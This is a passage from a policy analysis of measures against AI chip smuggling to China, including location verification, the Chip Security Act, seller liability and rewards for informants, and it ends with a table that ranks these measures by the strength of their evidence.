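The equipment for location verification is cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to update its chips' built-in software, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than the price of two B300 servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its plan also relies on following up leads with physical inspections, which cost far more than sending messages to a chip.

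Inspections are necessary because a smuggler can disconnect a chip so that it stops reporting. Suppose there are 1 million chips abroad and smugglers have taken 30,000, all of which have stopped reporting. If 5% of the other 970,000 have also stopped because of repairs or network faults, inspectors have to account for 78,500 chips.

30,000 ÷ 78,500 = 38%

A silent chip would then be about 13 times as likely to have been smuggled as a chip chosen at random, which has a 3% chance. Inspectors would do better still by starting with owners with hundreds of silent chips. CSET therefore treats the method mainly as a source of leads. It recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent operator run the landmarks.

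Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where its GPUs are. It runs on the customer's servers and combines data it collects on the GPUs with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date.

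The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Even if all were Blackwells, they would be about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A smuggler would presumably stop running the software, so its value depends on what Nvidia does when a customer's GPUs stop reporting. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

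The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give owners time to move chips around. Commerce could fix this by requiring random visits.

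The deadline is a bigger weakness. The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing about threefold a year, about two-thirds of the total at the end of that year will have been added during the year. Chips exported before the requirement takes effect would not need a security mechanism, though a later software update could add one.

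Chipmakers have fought the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark.

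Nvidia's deeper objection is that customers may refuse to buy chips they suspect of containing back doors. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, answers that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not see what the chip was computing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that Nvidia is mainly worried about losing foreign buyers' trust, and with it market share. That risk is real, because buyers may choose Huawei even if their suspicions are wrong. But Nvidia already requires tracking of its own customers, so it can hardly argue that customers would find it unacceptable.

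Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not fit the complex way companies build, deploy and move chips. This is a better argument against relying on location checks alone than against using them to decide where to send an inspector.

### Duties and liability for sellers

Only sellers see every large order, and they already have to look into their buyers. How carefully they do so depends partly on what carelessness costs them. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If a seller's profit is 60% of the price, the expected fine exceeds the profit once the chance of paying the maximum fine is above 30%.

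BIS rarely demands the maximum fine. In 2023 it fined the American company Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei without licences, which it said was more than twice the estimated profit. A fine of twice the profit would deter a seller who thinks only of money if the chance of paying it were above a half, but the actual chance is much lower. Even if investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips, they still have to prove that the seller knew where the chips were going.

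The EU's agreement with Philip Morris made the company pay the lost tax whether or not it was at fault, so the EU did not have to prove what the company knew. Seizures of its genuine cigarettes later fell sharply, though the cause is unproven. A similar rule could charge the maker or first seller a fixed sum for each chip found in China. This would sometimes punish a careful seller for a customer's lie, but sellers could protect themselves by requiring a deposit that the buyer gets back after passing inspections.

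A duty to report suspicious orders would cost sellers less and would help when a rejected buyer, such as Zheng's group, tries another seller. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

The American trade in opioid painkillers shows that a reporting duty can fail. Wholesalers had long been required to report orders of unusual size or frequency to the government, but in 2022 the three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims that they had let suspicious orders through. As with the duty proposed for chips, the goods were genuine and a few large firms sold most of them. The duty did little until those firms faced serious lawsuits.

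The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gone further with chip factories. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to such risks by requiring factories and the firms that package chips to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips unless the designer is approved or the evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Server makers do not have to presume that a large order from an unknown cloud company is for China.

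Nvidia has promised stricter checks on itself. It is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and was considering outside candidates in late November. It will also keep visiting customers after shipment. A compliance officer who reported only to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, would find it hard to question Huang's own dealings, such as those with Alice Huang. Nvidia has not said whether the officer will be able to stop a sale, and the post's value will depend on that.

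### Paying informants

People inside a scheme know things that sellers and inspectors cannot see. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of fraud against organisations for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees.

The evidence that financial rewards produce more tips is good but not conclusive. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. Informants in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers, because many frauds there are against public insurance. The gap is large, but other differences between health care and other industries may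 contribute to it.

Rewards for tips seem well suited to chip smuggling because it needs so many helpers. A labeller paid by the day has little reason to protect the organiser if informing would earn a few million dollars. A warehouse firm's tip has already led agents to the pallets in New Jersey.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects in the cases they report. A share of the fine works well when the violator is a large company. If BIS fined a server maker $100 million, the informant would receive $10 million to $30 million. But a shell company may have no money to pay a fine, and American customs once collected almost none of the penalties it imposed for counterfeiting. Paying informants a share of the seized goods' value instead would avoid this problem. At 10%,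 the tip about the $30.3 million of goods in New Jersey would have been worth about $3 million.

Rewards may lead informants to wait for a scheme to grow so that they can claim more money. The risk that a colleague will report first limits this, especially in a scheme with dozens of helpers. Informants in Malaysia or Hong Kong would also need to be confident that BIS could keep their names secret, and a reward does not provide that confidence.

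### Bills in the defence package

Three chip bills are likely to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, but the proposal to pay informants is not among them. Senator Tim Scott signalled his support for the three bills on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval they needed to be included. None of the three was law in early December.

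The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three aimed mainly at smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for Blackwells, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy. The bill also covers remote access, which would give the new limits on renting chips a firmer legal basis.

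The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips. This could slow the Chinese chipmakers that stand to gain if smuggling falls, but it would not stop the smuggling of servers.

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they work, not by how much they could achieve. Location verification, for example, ranks last because nobody has published results from using it against smugglers.

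| Measure | Strength of evidence | What the evidence shows | Status, early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for informants | Moderate to strong | Tips exposed 43% of frauds in one large study; a tip led to the New Jersey goods | Bill introduced in 2025, not law | Shell companies may never pay the fines that fund rewards |
| Duties and liability for sellers | Moderate | Seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes fell by 84%, cause unproven; checks blocked the Zheng orders | Duties in force; Nvidia seeking a compliance chief | Hard to prove what a seller knew |
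| Item-level tracking | Moderate | EU scans exposed copied Ozempic serial numbers; tobacco codes did not shrink the illicit market | Makers keep their own records; no central chip registry | Nobody in China has to scan |
| More inspectors and end-use checks | Weak to moderate | Random checks should find large gaps; dummy servers allegedly fooled a company audit | About 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, for all goods | Advance warning and refusal of access |
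| Licences for transit countries | Weak | Trade bans on Russia cut direct sales, but other suppliers made up much of the loss | In force since 19 November for five countries | Smugglers can switch countries |
| Location verification | Weak | Sound physics, no published results against smugglers | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 GPUs; Chip Security Act pending | Smugglers can disconnect chips |
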